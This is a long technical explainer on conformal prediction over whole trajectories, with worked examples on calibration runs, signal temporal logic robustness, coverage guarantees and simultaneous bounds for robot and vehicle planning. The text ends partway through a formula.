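# Conformal prediction over whole trajectories for safe planning and control

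## Why a whole run can serve as one data point

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a bound on its next error. The user chooses the probability with which the bound should hold, and the method assumes nothing about how the predictor works or how the data are distributed. Since 2021, researchers in forecasting, robotics and control have applied it to whole trajectories. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of states of a system or its surroundings over a fixed number of time steps T. Planners and controllers use the resulting bounds as safety margins, often where the predictions come from neural networks too complex to analyse directly.

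A robot crossing a square among pedestrians is a typical example. It uses a trajectory predictor, a model that maps observed states to predicted future states, to estimate where the pedestrians will be over the next few seconds from their recent positions. If the robot keeps half a metre from the predicted positions, it may hit someone when the predictor is off by a metre, but if it keeps five metres away, it may never get across. Its designers need a distance that the prediction error will exceed with at most a small probability chosen in advance.

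### Split conformal prediction

Most of the work on trajectories uses a simple variant called split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe it in four steps:

1. Divide the recorded cases into two sets and train the predictor on one of them.
2. Apply the trained predictor to the K cases in the other set, the calibration set, and give each case a score: one number that measures how wrong the prediction was (the literature's "nonconformity score"). For a single position, the distance between prediction and truth will do.
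3. Choose a failure probability δ, the user's limit on the chance that the bound breaks. Sort the K scores in increasing order and take the p-th smallest as the bound C, where p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, return every outcome whose score would be at most C. Around a predicted position, this prediction region is a disc of radius C.

Write R(1), …, R(K) for the calibration scores and R(0) for the score of the new case, which nobody knows yet when the robot has to act. The guarantee is

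P(R(0) ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ,

and 1 − δ is the promised coverage.

The proof requires the K+1 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K+1. The new score is at most C, the p-th smallest calibration score, exactly when fewer than p calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is at most p. This has probability p/(K+1), which is at least 1 − δ because p is (K+1)(1−δ) rounded up. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

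If K = 19 and δ = 0.05, then p = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the bound is the largest of the 19 calibration scores. It fails only if the new score is larger than all of them, which happens one time in twenty. With K = 18, p is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score, so the method can return only an infinite bound. With K = 39, the bound is the second-largest score, so a single unusually large error in the calibration set no longer determines it.

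The argument does not depend on the quality of the predictor. As Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, the coverage holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly, although C is then large. The guarantee is also not needlessly loose, because the coverage is at most 1 − δ + 1/(K+1) if the scores have a continuous joint distribution. This upper limit is given in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who also test the recipe on a simulated robot that locates two target regions with noisy sensors. They ran 500 repetitions with δ = 0.05, each with a fresh calibration set and a fresh test case. The bound held in 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 per cent of cases for K = 100, 500 and 1,000. These percentages vary by about one point by chance, so all three are consistent with the theory.

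The calibration cases must play no part in training. A predictor usually makes smaller errors on data it was fitted to than on a new case, so calibrating on training data would make the K+1 scores no longer exchangeable. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that its probability averages over the draw of both the calibration set and the new case. The probability for one particular calibration set may be somewhat more or less than 1 − δ.

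### Why the time steps of one run do not count separately

A recording of one pedestrian over 20 time steps contains 20 prediction errors, but they can't be treated as 20 separate data points because errors persist from step to step. Twenty separate data points would be enough for δ = 0.05 by the count above. If a pedestrian walks faster than predicted, however, the true position is ahead of the predicted one at step 5, and almost certainly at steps 6 and 7 as well. The 20 errors therefore carry far less information than 20 separate encounters would, and shuffling their order changes their joint distribution.

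Suppose, as an extreme case, that the error is constant within each run and varies only between runs. Twenty steps of one run then give 20 copies of the same number, and the recipe returns that number as C. A second run, with its own constant error, exceeds C half the time, so the failure probability is 50 per cent instead of the 5 per cent the user asked for. Pooling five runs gives 100 scores and p = ⌈101 × 0.95⌉ = 96, but the 96th smallest score belongs to the worst of the five runs. A sixth run is worse still with probability one in six, or about 17 per cent. Nothing in the calculation reveals the problem, since a K of 100 looks ample.

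Real errors are less persistent than that, and dependence does not always reduce coverage so much. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, study a related problem, in which split conformal prediction uses the earlier steps of one long series to bound the error at the next step. In their simulation, each noise term is the sum of the latest t + 1 independent random shocks, so noise terms up to t steps apart share shocks. The method reaches its target coverage of 90 per cent when t = 0, where the noise terms are independent. It falls short for every larger t, by an amount that looks proportional to t/n for a series of length n.

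Their theory explains the pattern with a "switch coefficient". To compute it, one deletes a block of steps from the series to leave a gap, rearranges the remaining pieces so that an earlier step replaces the last one, and measures how far the distribution of the rearranged series is from that of the original order. The average of this distance over all earlier steps limits the loss of coverage. If dependence fades quickly and the series is long, the rearrangement changes the distribution little, so little coverage is lost.

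Those conditions seldom hold for robots moving among pedestrians. An encounter lasts a few seconds, and the errors may persist for all of it. Predictions also typically get worse the further ahead they reach, so the errors at step 1 and step 20 have different distributions. Safety also requires a bound that covers every step of the crossing, not only the next one. Statisticians have developed other methods for users who have only a single series. The review *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) sorts them into four families, which weight past data, combine ensembles of predictors, adjust the error level online, or work with blocks of time steps. These methods can learn from one series, but they generally give up part of the finite-sample guarantee.

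### One score per independent run

For the robot, each data point can be a whole run. The data are K encounters with pedestrians, drawn independently from the same source, and one fixed formula reduces each run to a single score. The score can be the prediction error at one chosen step, or the largest error over the whole run, which leads to bounds for many time steps at once. Because the runs are independent and the formula is the same for all of them, the scores are independent and share a common distribution, so the proof for individual cases also holds for runs. Errors within a run may persist, grow, oscillate or depend on each other in ways that nobody could model, because the whole run counts as one draw.

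In the example with constant errors, 19 runs now give 19 scores, and the largest bounds the error of a twentieth run with probability 95 per cent. The 380 time steps in those runs count as 19 data points, which is correct because the error is the same at every step of a run.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, where they monitor a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They compute an uncertainty score at every time step, smooth the sequence and keep only its maximum as the statistic for the run. They note that data from real robots are correlated in time, but that one statistic per run meets the exchangeability condition as long as the runs themselves are exchangeable.

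A second reason to score the whole run comes from a power-grid application, *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), in which the controller selects, during operation, the instants at which to certify safety. A bound for one fixed instant could fail at exactly those instants. The paper takes the maximum over each simulated run, so the bound covers all instants together. This also avoids treating overlapping windows of one run as independent samples.

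Training and calibration data also have to be split by whole runs. If some time steps of a run went into training and others into calibration, the predictor would be tested on a run it was partly trained on. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) therefore splits its data this way. It also gives an infinite score to any calibration run in which a required prediction is missing. Dropping such runs would make the predictor look better than it is, because the runs on which it failed would be left out.

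### What this costs

Treating each run as one data point greatly reduces the number of data points. A laboratory that has logged an hour of continuous driving may have tens of thousands of time steps but only a handful of independent runs, and δ = 0.05 requires at least 19. The approach can't be used for a system that operates only once, such as a single national economy. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues mention an alternative that calibrates on a single trajectory, but it assumes that the states settle into a stationary distribution and become approximately independent when far enough apart in time.

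The horizon is also fixed. Calibration runs of 20 steps support a bound on 20 steps, but not on step 21. A finite horizon also rules out guarantees about behaviour in the limit, such as stability. This matters little for a robot crossing a square, but it matters more for a machine that runs without a natural end, where the engineer has to decide what counts as one run and whether successive runs are exchangeable.

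The guarantee's largest restriction is that it covers only new runs from the same source as the calibration runs. Pedestrians crossing a square on an icy morning come from a different source than pedestrians recorded there on dry summer afternoons. Ward and colleagues list such changes for their robot: different environmental conditions, different operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift. After such a change, the formula still returns a number, but the guarantee does not strictly hold. The robot can also cause the change itself if people step aside or speed up in response to its movement.

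### Signal temporal logic and robustness

An engineer can check some requirements, such as keeping a distance from pedestrians, separately at each time step. Other requirements concern order and timing. For example, a self-driving car may be allowed to drift from the centre of its lane if it returns within five seconds and then stays there for another five. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its formulas use logical and temporal operators to combine predicates, which are conditions of the form h(x) ≥ 0 on the state x at one time step. Each formula has a robustness ρ, a number computed from the run. The robustness of a formula is calculated recursively from that of its parts.

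| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness ρ at time t |
|---|---|---|
| predicate h(x) ≥ 0 | h is at least zero at time t | the value of h at time t |
| not φ | φ does not hold | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the larger of the two robustness values |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every step from t+a to t+b | the smallest robustness of φ over those steps |
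| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some step from t+a to t+b | the largest robustness of φ over those steps |

Formal definitions usually start from a smaller set of operators ("not", "and" and "until") and derive the rest. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to be true at some step in the interval and φ to be true up to that step. "Eventually φ" is then "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ".

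If ρ is positive, the run satisfies the formula; if ρ is negative, the run violates it. The size of ρ is the margin. Take an aircraft whose altitude over five time steps is as follows, in metres:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 800 | 770 | 760 | 780 | 825 |
| Altitude − 750 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 75 |
| Altitude − 810 | −10 | −40 | −50 | −30 | 15 |

For "always[0,4] altitude ≥ 750", the predicate function h is altitude minus 750. The smallest of its five values is 10, so ρ = 10 and the run satisfies the requirement by ten metres. For "eventually[0,4] altitude ≥ 810", the rule takes the largest value of altitude minus 810, which is 15. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives min(10, 15) = 10. Raising the minimum altitude in the first requirement to 765 metres gives 760 − 765 = −5, a violation by five metres at step 2.

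We evaluate nested operators from the inside out. The formula "eventually[0,3] always[0,1] altitude ≥ 775" requires the aircraft to be at or above 775 metres for two consecutive steps at some point. Over the run, altitude minus 775 is 25, −5, −15, 5, 50. The inner "always" takes the smaller value of each neighbouring pair, which gives −5, −15, −15, 5. The outer "eventually" takes the largest of these, so ρ = 5, which comes from the last two steps of the run. The formula needs all five samples because the outer interval reaches to step 3 and the inner one adds another step. A formula whose intervals are all bounded needs only a run of finite length, and T has to be at least that long.

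Robustness suits conformal prediction for two reasons. First, the margin shows how much error the result can tolerate. If every altitude in the table were wrong by less than ten metres, the aircraft would still have stayed above 750. Second, ρ reduces a whole run to one number, so −ρ can serve as a score. With 19 independent test flights and δ = 0.05, the next flight from the same source has a probability of at least 95 per cent of matching or exceeding the lowest robustness among them.

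### Model predictive control and the origin of the approach

Most planning papers in this field use model predictive control (MPC). The controller solves an optimisation problem to choose control inputs for several steps ahead, applies only the first, observes the new state and plans again. Conformal bounds are added to the optimisation problem as extra distance to keep from the predicted positions of other agents.

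Conformal prediction is older than its use in control. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) credits Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vapnik and others with inventing it. The paper traces part of the method's background to Vovk's student years in Moscow, when weekly meetings with the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov led him to study exchangeable sequences. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published the standard book on the theory in 2005.

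The idea of treating a whole run as one data point came from forecasting. In *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (2021), Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar distinguished a dataset made of one long series, whose time steps are dependent, from a dataset of many independent series, such as medical records with one series per patient. In the second kind, each series counts as one observation. The researchers knew of no earlier method that applied conformal prediction to such datasets.

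In their synthetic tests, they trained a recurrent neural network on 1,000 series and calibrated it on another 1,000. The network observed 15 steps and predicted the next five, and the target was for all five true values to lie in their intervals 90 per cent of the time. Across ten noise settings, the average rate was between 90.6 and 94.6 per cent. A network trained to output quantiles directly reached only 57 to 67 per cent. That comparison is a little unfair to the quantile network, which had no correction for predicting several steps: five independent intervals that each hold 90 per cent of the time would all hold only 59 per cent of the time. The conformal intervals were also wider, by roughly three quarters in the settings with constant noise.

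Two papers from the autumn of 2022 applied the idea to control. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) treat the joint motion of all pedestrians around a robot as one random trajectory from an unknown distribution, and assume a dataset of independent draws from it. They credit the forecasting paper as inspiration, extend its result to any predictor and build the bounds into an MPC planner, which they test at a simulated intersection full of pedestrians. The closest earlier planner also used conformal prediction, but it represented all possible motions by a finite collection of training trajectories, so it could not give a safety guarantee for the plan.

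In the companion paper, *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) address monitoring rather than planning. They use the system's own runs as data, predict the rest of a run in progress, and bound the gap between its predicted and true robustness. They test the method on a simulated F-16 fighter and a self-driving car. Because the predictor forecasts states rather than whether a run satisfies one particular formula, an engineer can change the requirement without retraining the predictor.

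## Collecting calibration runs and reading the guarantee

The proof for whole runs requires the runs to be exchangeable, and engineers usually meet this condition by drawing them independently. This is easy in a controlled experiment. For the vehicle data in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026), the researchers randomly chose one of three driving policies (turn left, turn right or go straight) for each trajectory. If they had instead chosen one policy for each day of recording, a hundred runs from the same day would have shared a policy and might have provided little more information than a single run.

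Field recordings rarely have this form. Before counting runs, an engineer has to check for anything that two of them share but a new run in deployment would not.

### Choosing the sampling unit

People often enlarge a dataset by sliding a window along a recording. Ten minutes of driving at ten steps per second contain 5,921 eight-second windows, but neighbouring windows share 79 of their 80 steps. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that control researchers avoid such dependence by collecting many trajectories that start independently. Even windows that don't overlap share the road, the weather and the people in view, so the right unit here is the recording. We can either draw one window at random from each recording or give each recording one score.

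A random train-test split hides this mistake. If someone pools the time steps of the five runs with constant errors from the previous section, calibrates on a random half and tests on the other half, the bound will almost certainly equal the error of the worst run. Every test step will then lie within the bound, but a sixth run would exceed it with probability one in six. Shuffling makes any dataset look exchangeable. In *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) used 9,298 scanned handwritten digits whose original order is not exchangeable. After a random shuffle, their 95 per cent predictor erred about 5 per cent of the time. A more reliable test uses whole held-out recordings, preferably the most recent ones.

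Pedestrians who cross a square together react to each other and to the same traffic light, so a scene with six pedestrians counts as one data point. Its score can be the largest error over everyone in the scene. The resulting bound covers all the pedestrians in a new scene at once, which is what a planner needs.

When the same driver makes repeated runs, whether to count runs or drivers depends on the deployment. If the car will only ever encounter this driver, their runs are the right data, provided that they don't improve or tire along the way. If it will meet other drivers, 200 runs by five people amount to five draws from the population of drivers, and the engineer should recruit more people instead of recording more runs. The same reasoning applies to 200 runs at one crossing. *Safe Merging in Mixed Traffic with Confidence* (2024), which concerns cars joining a stream of human-driven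 vehicles, proves that two vehicles' trajectories are exchangeable by first assuming that the random quantities behind any two drivers' behaviour are exchangeable. Only the way the data were gathered can justify that assumption.

### Using several runs from each group

Keeping only one run per driver would waste data. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, study grouped data of this kind, such as repeated measurements on medical patients. One of their methods draws a single observation from each group. When a coverage guarantee is needed, they recommend repeating the draw many times and combining the results.

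Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) keep every observation but weight it in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. Their example is a study that samples classrooms and then several children in each. With K calibration groups, each group gets a weight of 1/(K+1), split equally among its observations. The remaining 1/(K+1) goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new group. The bound C is the smallest value for which the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − δ. If each group has one observation, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

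The method requires the groups to be exchangeable, as well as the observations within each group. Training and calibration data must be split by group. With K calibration groups, the finite scores have a total weight of K/(K+1), so a finite bound at δ = 0.05 requires at least 19 drivers, however many runs each contributes. The guarantee covers one observation from a new group. If the groups are scenes and the observations are pedestrians, it covers one pedestrian in a new scene. In a scene with six pedestrians, any of the six predictions could fail, so it is better to score the whole scene.

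*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use local data when a robot has already made a few runs at a new crossing. These runs can't simply join the calibration set, because their number is fixed while the sizes of the other groups arose in some other way. The method therefore assigns the new crossing's group the size of a randomly chosen "donor" group and removes the donor from calibration. It then uses half of the local runs to adjust the predictor and the rest to help set the bound.

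The coverage guarantee still holds, but it assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its other characteristics. Crossings could easily violate this assumption, because a busy crossing produces more encounters and probably larger prediction errors. Lee and colleagues' original method allows a group's size to depend on those characteristics.

### Unequal lengths and selective logging

Some pedestrians leave the square after 12 of the 20 time steps. Dropping their runs would restrict the guarantee to encounters that last the full 20 steps, and the robot can't know in advance which ones will. It is better to score every run with the same formula, such as the largest error up to the moment the pedestrian leaves. The bound then holds for a new pedestrian until that pedestrian leaves. If a run ends early because the tracker lost the pedestrian, the later error is unknown, so the cautious choice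 is to give that run an infinite score.

Logging rules can bias the scores in either direction. The recorded errors will be unusually large if a fleet saves data only when a safety driver intervenes, and unusually small if a laboratory deletes its crashed runs. Deciding which runs to save before their outcomes are known avoids this bias, for example by saving every encounter within ten metres or a random tenth of them. Selecting runs by a condition the robot can observe beforehand, such as daylight, is harmless if the robot then operates only in daylight.

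### Training, tuning and calibration sets

The rules for training data are much looser than those for calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the trained predictor as fixed once calibration begins, so engineers may train it on overlapping windows, public datasets or simulated runs, as long as the training data is independent of the calibration runs and the new run. When independent runs are scarce, they are better saved for calibration.

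Tuning requires runs that are not used for calibration. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone trains two predictors, compares them on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smaller error. Coverage of at least 1 − δ is then no longer guaranteed. The predictor was chosen partly because it happened to fit these K runs, and the new run played no part in the choice, so the calibration scores tend to be a little too low. Choosing between two predictors does less harm than choosing among fifty. The same problem arises when an engineer uses calibration runs to decide when to stop training or which score to use. A clean design therefore uses three sets of whole runs, for training, tuning and calibration, and a fourth if the engineer also wants to measure coverage.

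### The smallest usable number of runs

The bound C is finite only if its rank p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉ is at most K. Since K is a whole number, this means (K+1)(1−δ) ≤ K. Collecting the terms in K gives Kδ ≥ 1 − δ, so

K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

This gives a minimum of 19 runs for δ = 0.05, 99 for δ = 0.01 and 999 for δ = 0.001. The minimum rises quickly when several bounds have to hold together. The simplest way to cover all time steps of a run is to divide δ equally among them. With δ = 0.05 and 20 steps, each step gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the minimum becomes 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 runs. With 60 steps it is 1,199.

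At the minimum, a single faulty sensor reading can set the safety margin for every later run.

### What one calibration set delivers

If a thousand teams each collect their own calibration runs, compute a bound with δ = 0.05, and make one new run, the bound will hold for at least 950 of the teams on average. This is the marginal guarantee. But an operator who uses one calibration set for a thousand new runs may find that the bound holds for 930 of them, or for 970.

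The distribution of this coverage is known exactly. Let F(r) be the probability that a new score is at most r, so that F(C) is the coverage that a fixed bound C delivers. If the scores are independent and continuous, the values F(R(1)), …, F(R(K)) are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage F(C) is the p-th smallest of these, and the p-th smallest of K uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution:

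F(C) ~ Beta(p, K+1−p).

Its mean is p/(K+1), and its variance is roughly δ(1−δ)/(K+2). For K = 200 and δ = 0.05, the standard deviation is √(0.0475/202), or about 1.5 percentage points. For K = 2,000, it is about 0.5 points. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many runs.

With 200 runs, about 45 per cent of calibration sets give less than the nominal 95 per cent coverage, and one in ten gives less than 93 per cent. With only 19 runs, the chance of coverage below 90 per cent is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. The marginal guarantee still holds in all these cases because it is an average over calibration sets, and sets with higher coverage offset those with lower coverage.

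*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. With a target of 90 per cent, that many points typically give coverage between 88 and 92 per cent. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), which describes a robot controller that must recognise unfamiliar inputs, suggests using the probability distribution of the coverage to decide how many calibration runs to record. Engineers choose an acceptable range for the coverage and compute the probability that it falls within that range for each size of calibration set.

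A finite test set adds its own noise to the measured coverage, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out. If an engineer calibrates on 200 runs and measures coverage on another 100, the measured figure has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so a result of 92 or 97 per cent is not evidence of a fault or of unusual quality.

### Making the guarantee hold for the set at hand

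An operator who wants more than an average can ask for a calibration-conditional guarantee: with confidence 1 − β over the draw of the calibration runs, the coverage obtained with them is at least 1 − δ. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction achieves this if one takes a slightly higher quantile of the scores. The simplest version replaces the level 1 − δ by

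1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

For K = 2,000 and δ = β = 0.05, the square root is 0.027, so the level rises from 95 to 97.7 per cent. The bound moves from the 1,901st smallest score to the 1,956th. This formula is crude, and at these values of δ and β it gives no finite bound for K below about 600. Lindemann and colleagues also list a variant that works better for small δ, which uses the level 1 − δ + √(2δ ln(1/β)/K) + 2 ln(1/β)/K.

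Vovk's exact version counts scores instead. The coverage falls short of 1 − δ only if too few calibration scores lie above the true (1−δ)-quantile, and the number above it follows a binomial distribution with K trials and probability δ. With K = 200 and δ = 0.05, the chance of four or fewer is 2.6 per cent, and of five or fewer 6.2 per cent. For β = 0.05, at most four scores can therefore be left above the bound, so the bound is the 196th smallest score instead of the 191st.

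| Rank of the score used as the bound (δ = β = 0.05) | K = 200 | K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 191 | 1,901 |
| Simple formula | no finite bound | 1,956 |
| Formula for small δ | no finite bound | 1,932 |
| Exact binomial version | 196 | 1,917 |

The exact version has little downside, and there is little reason to use the others except that they are easier to write down. The exact version raises the minimum number of runs at δ = 0.05 from 19 to 59, the smallest K for which 0.95ᴷ is at most 0.05.

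Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that using a higher rank barely raises the bound where the scores lie close together, but can raise it more than necessary where they are sparse, as they often are among the largest errors. They compare this correction with distributionally robust optimisation, which instead adds a fixed amount to the bound. This can avoid the excess, but the right amount depends on properties of the unknown distribution. Their experiments, which include trajectory prediction for autonomous driving, support these findings.

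All these corrections require independent runs, because exchangeability alone does not force the quantiles of the calibration scores to settle near the true ones. Splitting the data also matters. When Bian and Barber wrote *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), they knew of no comparable finite-sample results for other distribution-free methods. Full conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate outcome instead of splitting the data, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which its coverage drops to zero on a fraction of datasets that is close to δ.

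### Averages over easy and hard scenes

The coverage guarantee is an average over all scenes, so a bound can satisfy it and still fail often in one type of scene. Suppose nine tenths of a robot's encounters are easy, with one pedestrian walking straight ahead, and one tenth are hard, with a crowd coming off a tram. A single bound could hold in 99 per cent of the easy scenes and 59 per cent of the hard ones. Overall coverage would be 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95 per cent, as promised, although the bound would fail in about two out of five crowds. Neither more runs nor Vovk's correction would help, because these failures are not due to chance in the calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends measuring coverage separately for each group and reporting the lowest figure.

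Ideally the bound would hold with probability 1 − δ in every situation, given everything the robot observes. No useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Vovk proved a version of this result, and Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the argument as follows. Suppose a method has this guarantee for every possible distribution, and consider any situation x and any outcome y, however absurd. Suppose also that we alter the distribution so that, with a tiny probability ε, it produces exactly x followed by y. If x otherwise has probability zero, as it does when positions and speeds are continuous, then y follows x almost surely under the altered distribution. The method must then include y in its region at x with probability at least 1 − δ. But for small enough ε, a calibration set drawn from the altered distribution almost never differs from one drawn from the original, so the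 method must include y with practically the same probability under the original distribution too.

Since y was arbitrary, the region must include each possible outcome with probability at least 1 − δ. For a quantity such as a position along a road, with δ = 0.05, the region is therefore infinitely long at least 95 per cent of the time. This happens under every distribution with continuous observations, even the most well-behaved. An engineer can avoid it by making stronger assumptions, for example that the errors follow a particular statistical model, or by accepting a weaker guarantee.

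### Calibrating by type of scene

The usual way to ask for less is to sort situations into a few types. The engineer computes a separate bound for each type from the calibration runs of that type, and the robot uses the bound for the type it is in. Vovk showed that the probability of failure is then at most δ within every type, because runs of the same type are exchangeable. The engineer may use the training data to choose the types, but not the calibration scores. The robot must also be able to recognise the type when it makes the prediction, so "the pedestrian will turn back" can't be a type if the robot learns of it only afterwards.

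In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this on nuPlan, a dataset with more than 1,300 hours of real driving. They calibrated a neural network's eight-second predictions separately for four types of scene and measured how often the true path stayed inside the region at every time step. The areas are averages in square metres.

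| Type of scene | Coverage, δ = 0.1 | Area, δ = 0.1 | Coverage, δ = 0.05 | Area, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 | 99.0% | 529 |
| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 | 96.5% | 390 |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 | 93.7% | 657 |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 | 95.8% | 1,313 |

At δ = 0.1, the regions at intersections are seven times as large as in normal driving. A single bound for all scenes would probably have been too small for intersections and needlessly large elsewhere, although Shu and colleagues do not report that comparison. Coverage for lane changes falls slightly short of the target at both δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In normal driving, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the regions more than five times as large, even though coverage at δ = 0.1 already exceeded 95 per cent.

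Two features of the experiment make the coverage figures look stronger than they are. The network proposes several possible futures for each vehicle, and a case counts as covered if the region around any one of them contains the true path. The calibration also treats each vehicle, rather than each scene, as a data point, so vehicles at the same intersection are counted separately. The scene labels are also imprecise, since the "roundabout" scenes are those that nuPlan tags as pick-up and drop-off areas.

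Each type also needs enough runs of its own. Dividing 200 runs equally among four types leaves 50 for each, and the standard deviation of the coverage within a type rises from 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points. If a type makes up one run in a hundred, a team needs to record 1,900 runs on average to get the 19 that a finite bound requires.

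## Turning prediction errors into bounds on a whole motion

A robot crossing a square can hit a pedestrian at any of the 20 time steps it plans for, so it needs simultaneous coverage, meaning that the true positions lie in their prediction regions at every step of the run. Separate bounds for single steps do not provide this. Suppose each of 20 regions contains the true position in 95 per cent of runs. All 20 do so in 95 per cent of runs if the steps all fail in the same runs, in 36 per cent if they fail independently, and in none if no two steps fail in the same run. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which concerns a robot balancing on a ball, calibrates each step on its own, so its guarantee holds only step by step.

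Write R_t for the prediction error at step t, the distance between the true and the predicted position. The task is to find radii C_1, …, C_T such that

P(R_t ≤ C_t for every t from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

The errors can come from predictions for all T steps made at the start of the run, or from one-step predictions updated at each step. Lindemann and colleagues prove the guarantee for both cases in their planning paper, and the same constructions work for both.

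### The union bound

The simplest solution is the equal division of δ among the steps from the previous section. For each step t, we take the K calibration errors at that step and compute a conformal bound C_t at level 1 − δ/T instead of 1 − δ. Each bound then fails with probability at most δ/T. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities, so

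P(R_t > C_t for some t) ≤ T × δ/T = δ.

Statisticians also call this the Bonferroni correction. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues used it for their forecasts, and the first planning papers adopted it. The correction requires no assumption about how errors at different steps are related and no data beyond the calibration runs. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to δ.

The sum equals the true failure probability only if two steps never fail in the same run. Because errors persist from step to step, a run that fails at one step usually fails at others too, and the sum counts it once for each failure. This makes the radii larger than necessary.

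### One score for the whole run

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the sum by reducing each run to its largest weighted error,

R = max(α_1 R_1, …, α_T R_T),

where the weights α_t are positive numbers fixed before calibration. The bound C comes from the K scores in the usual way, at the full level 1 − δ.

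A maximum is at most C exactly when every term is at most C, so R ≤ C means that R_t ≤ C/α_t for every t. By the ordinary conformal argument, R ≤ C has probability at least 1 − δ, so the discs with radii C/α_t all hold simultaneously with at least that probability. The level does not depend on T, so 19 calibration runs are enough for δ = 0.05 at any horizon, whereas the union bound needs 399 for 20 steps.

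With K = 99, T = 5 and δ = 0.05, the union bound uses level 0.99 at each step, so it takes the error of rank ⌈100 × 0.99⌉ = 99, which is the largest recorded at that step. The five maxima may come from five different runs. The single score has rank ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the exact scores of the four worst runs do not affect the result.

The weights matter because predictions usually get worse with time. If every weight is 1, the largest error in a run is nearly always at the last step, so the errors at that step determine the radius for every earlier step too.

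Suppose the predictor only gets each pedestrian's walking speed wrong, by an amount v that stays constant during the run. With steps of half a second, the error after t steps is 0.5 × t × v. Suppose also that the 95th smallest v among the 99 calibration runs is 0.4 metres per second and the largest is 1.0. Since errors grow in proportion to t, the natural weights are α_t = 1/t.

| Radius in metres at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
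|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Largest error, unweighted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Largest error, weighted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The weighted and unweighted scores both give 95 per cent coverage, but the unweighted disc at step 1 has 25 times the area of the weighted one. The robot is most likely to be close to a pedestrian at the early steps, so the wasted space matters more there. The union bound gives 99 per cent coverage, because a run with a large v breaks all five bounds at once, but the extra four points require radii two and a half times as large.

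### Choosing the weights

Any positive weights give valid coverage if they are chosen without using the calibration runs, as with any other tuning. A poor choice only makes some discs larger than necessary. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them doubles C and leaves every radius C/α_t unchanged.

In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues set α_t to one divided by the largest error at step t among M separate runs. Every weighted error in those runs then lies between 0 and 1, and no step dominates merely because it is further ahead. The M runs may be the ones used to train the predictor. Errors on training runs are usually smaller than errors on new runs, but if they are smaller by the same factor at every step, the factor cancels. However, a single odd run can determine the weight of a step. A median or a high quantile would be less sensitive to such runs than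 the maximum, and coverage would still hold.

Cleaveland and colleagues instead compute the weights by optimisation. On the M separate runs, they solve

minimise the (1−δ)-quantile of R(1), …, R(M)

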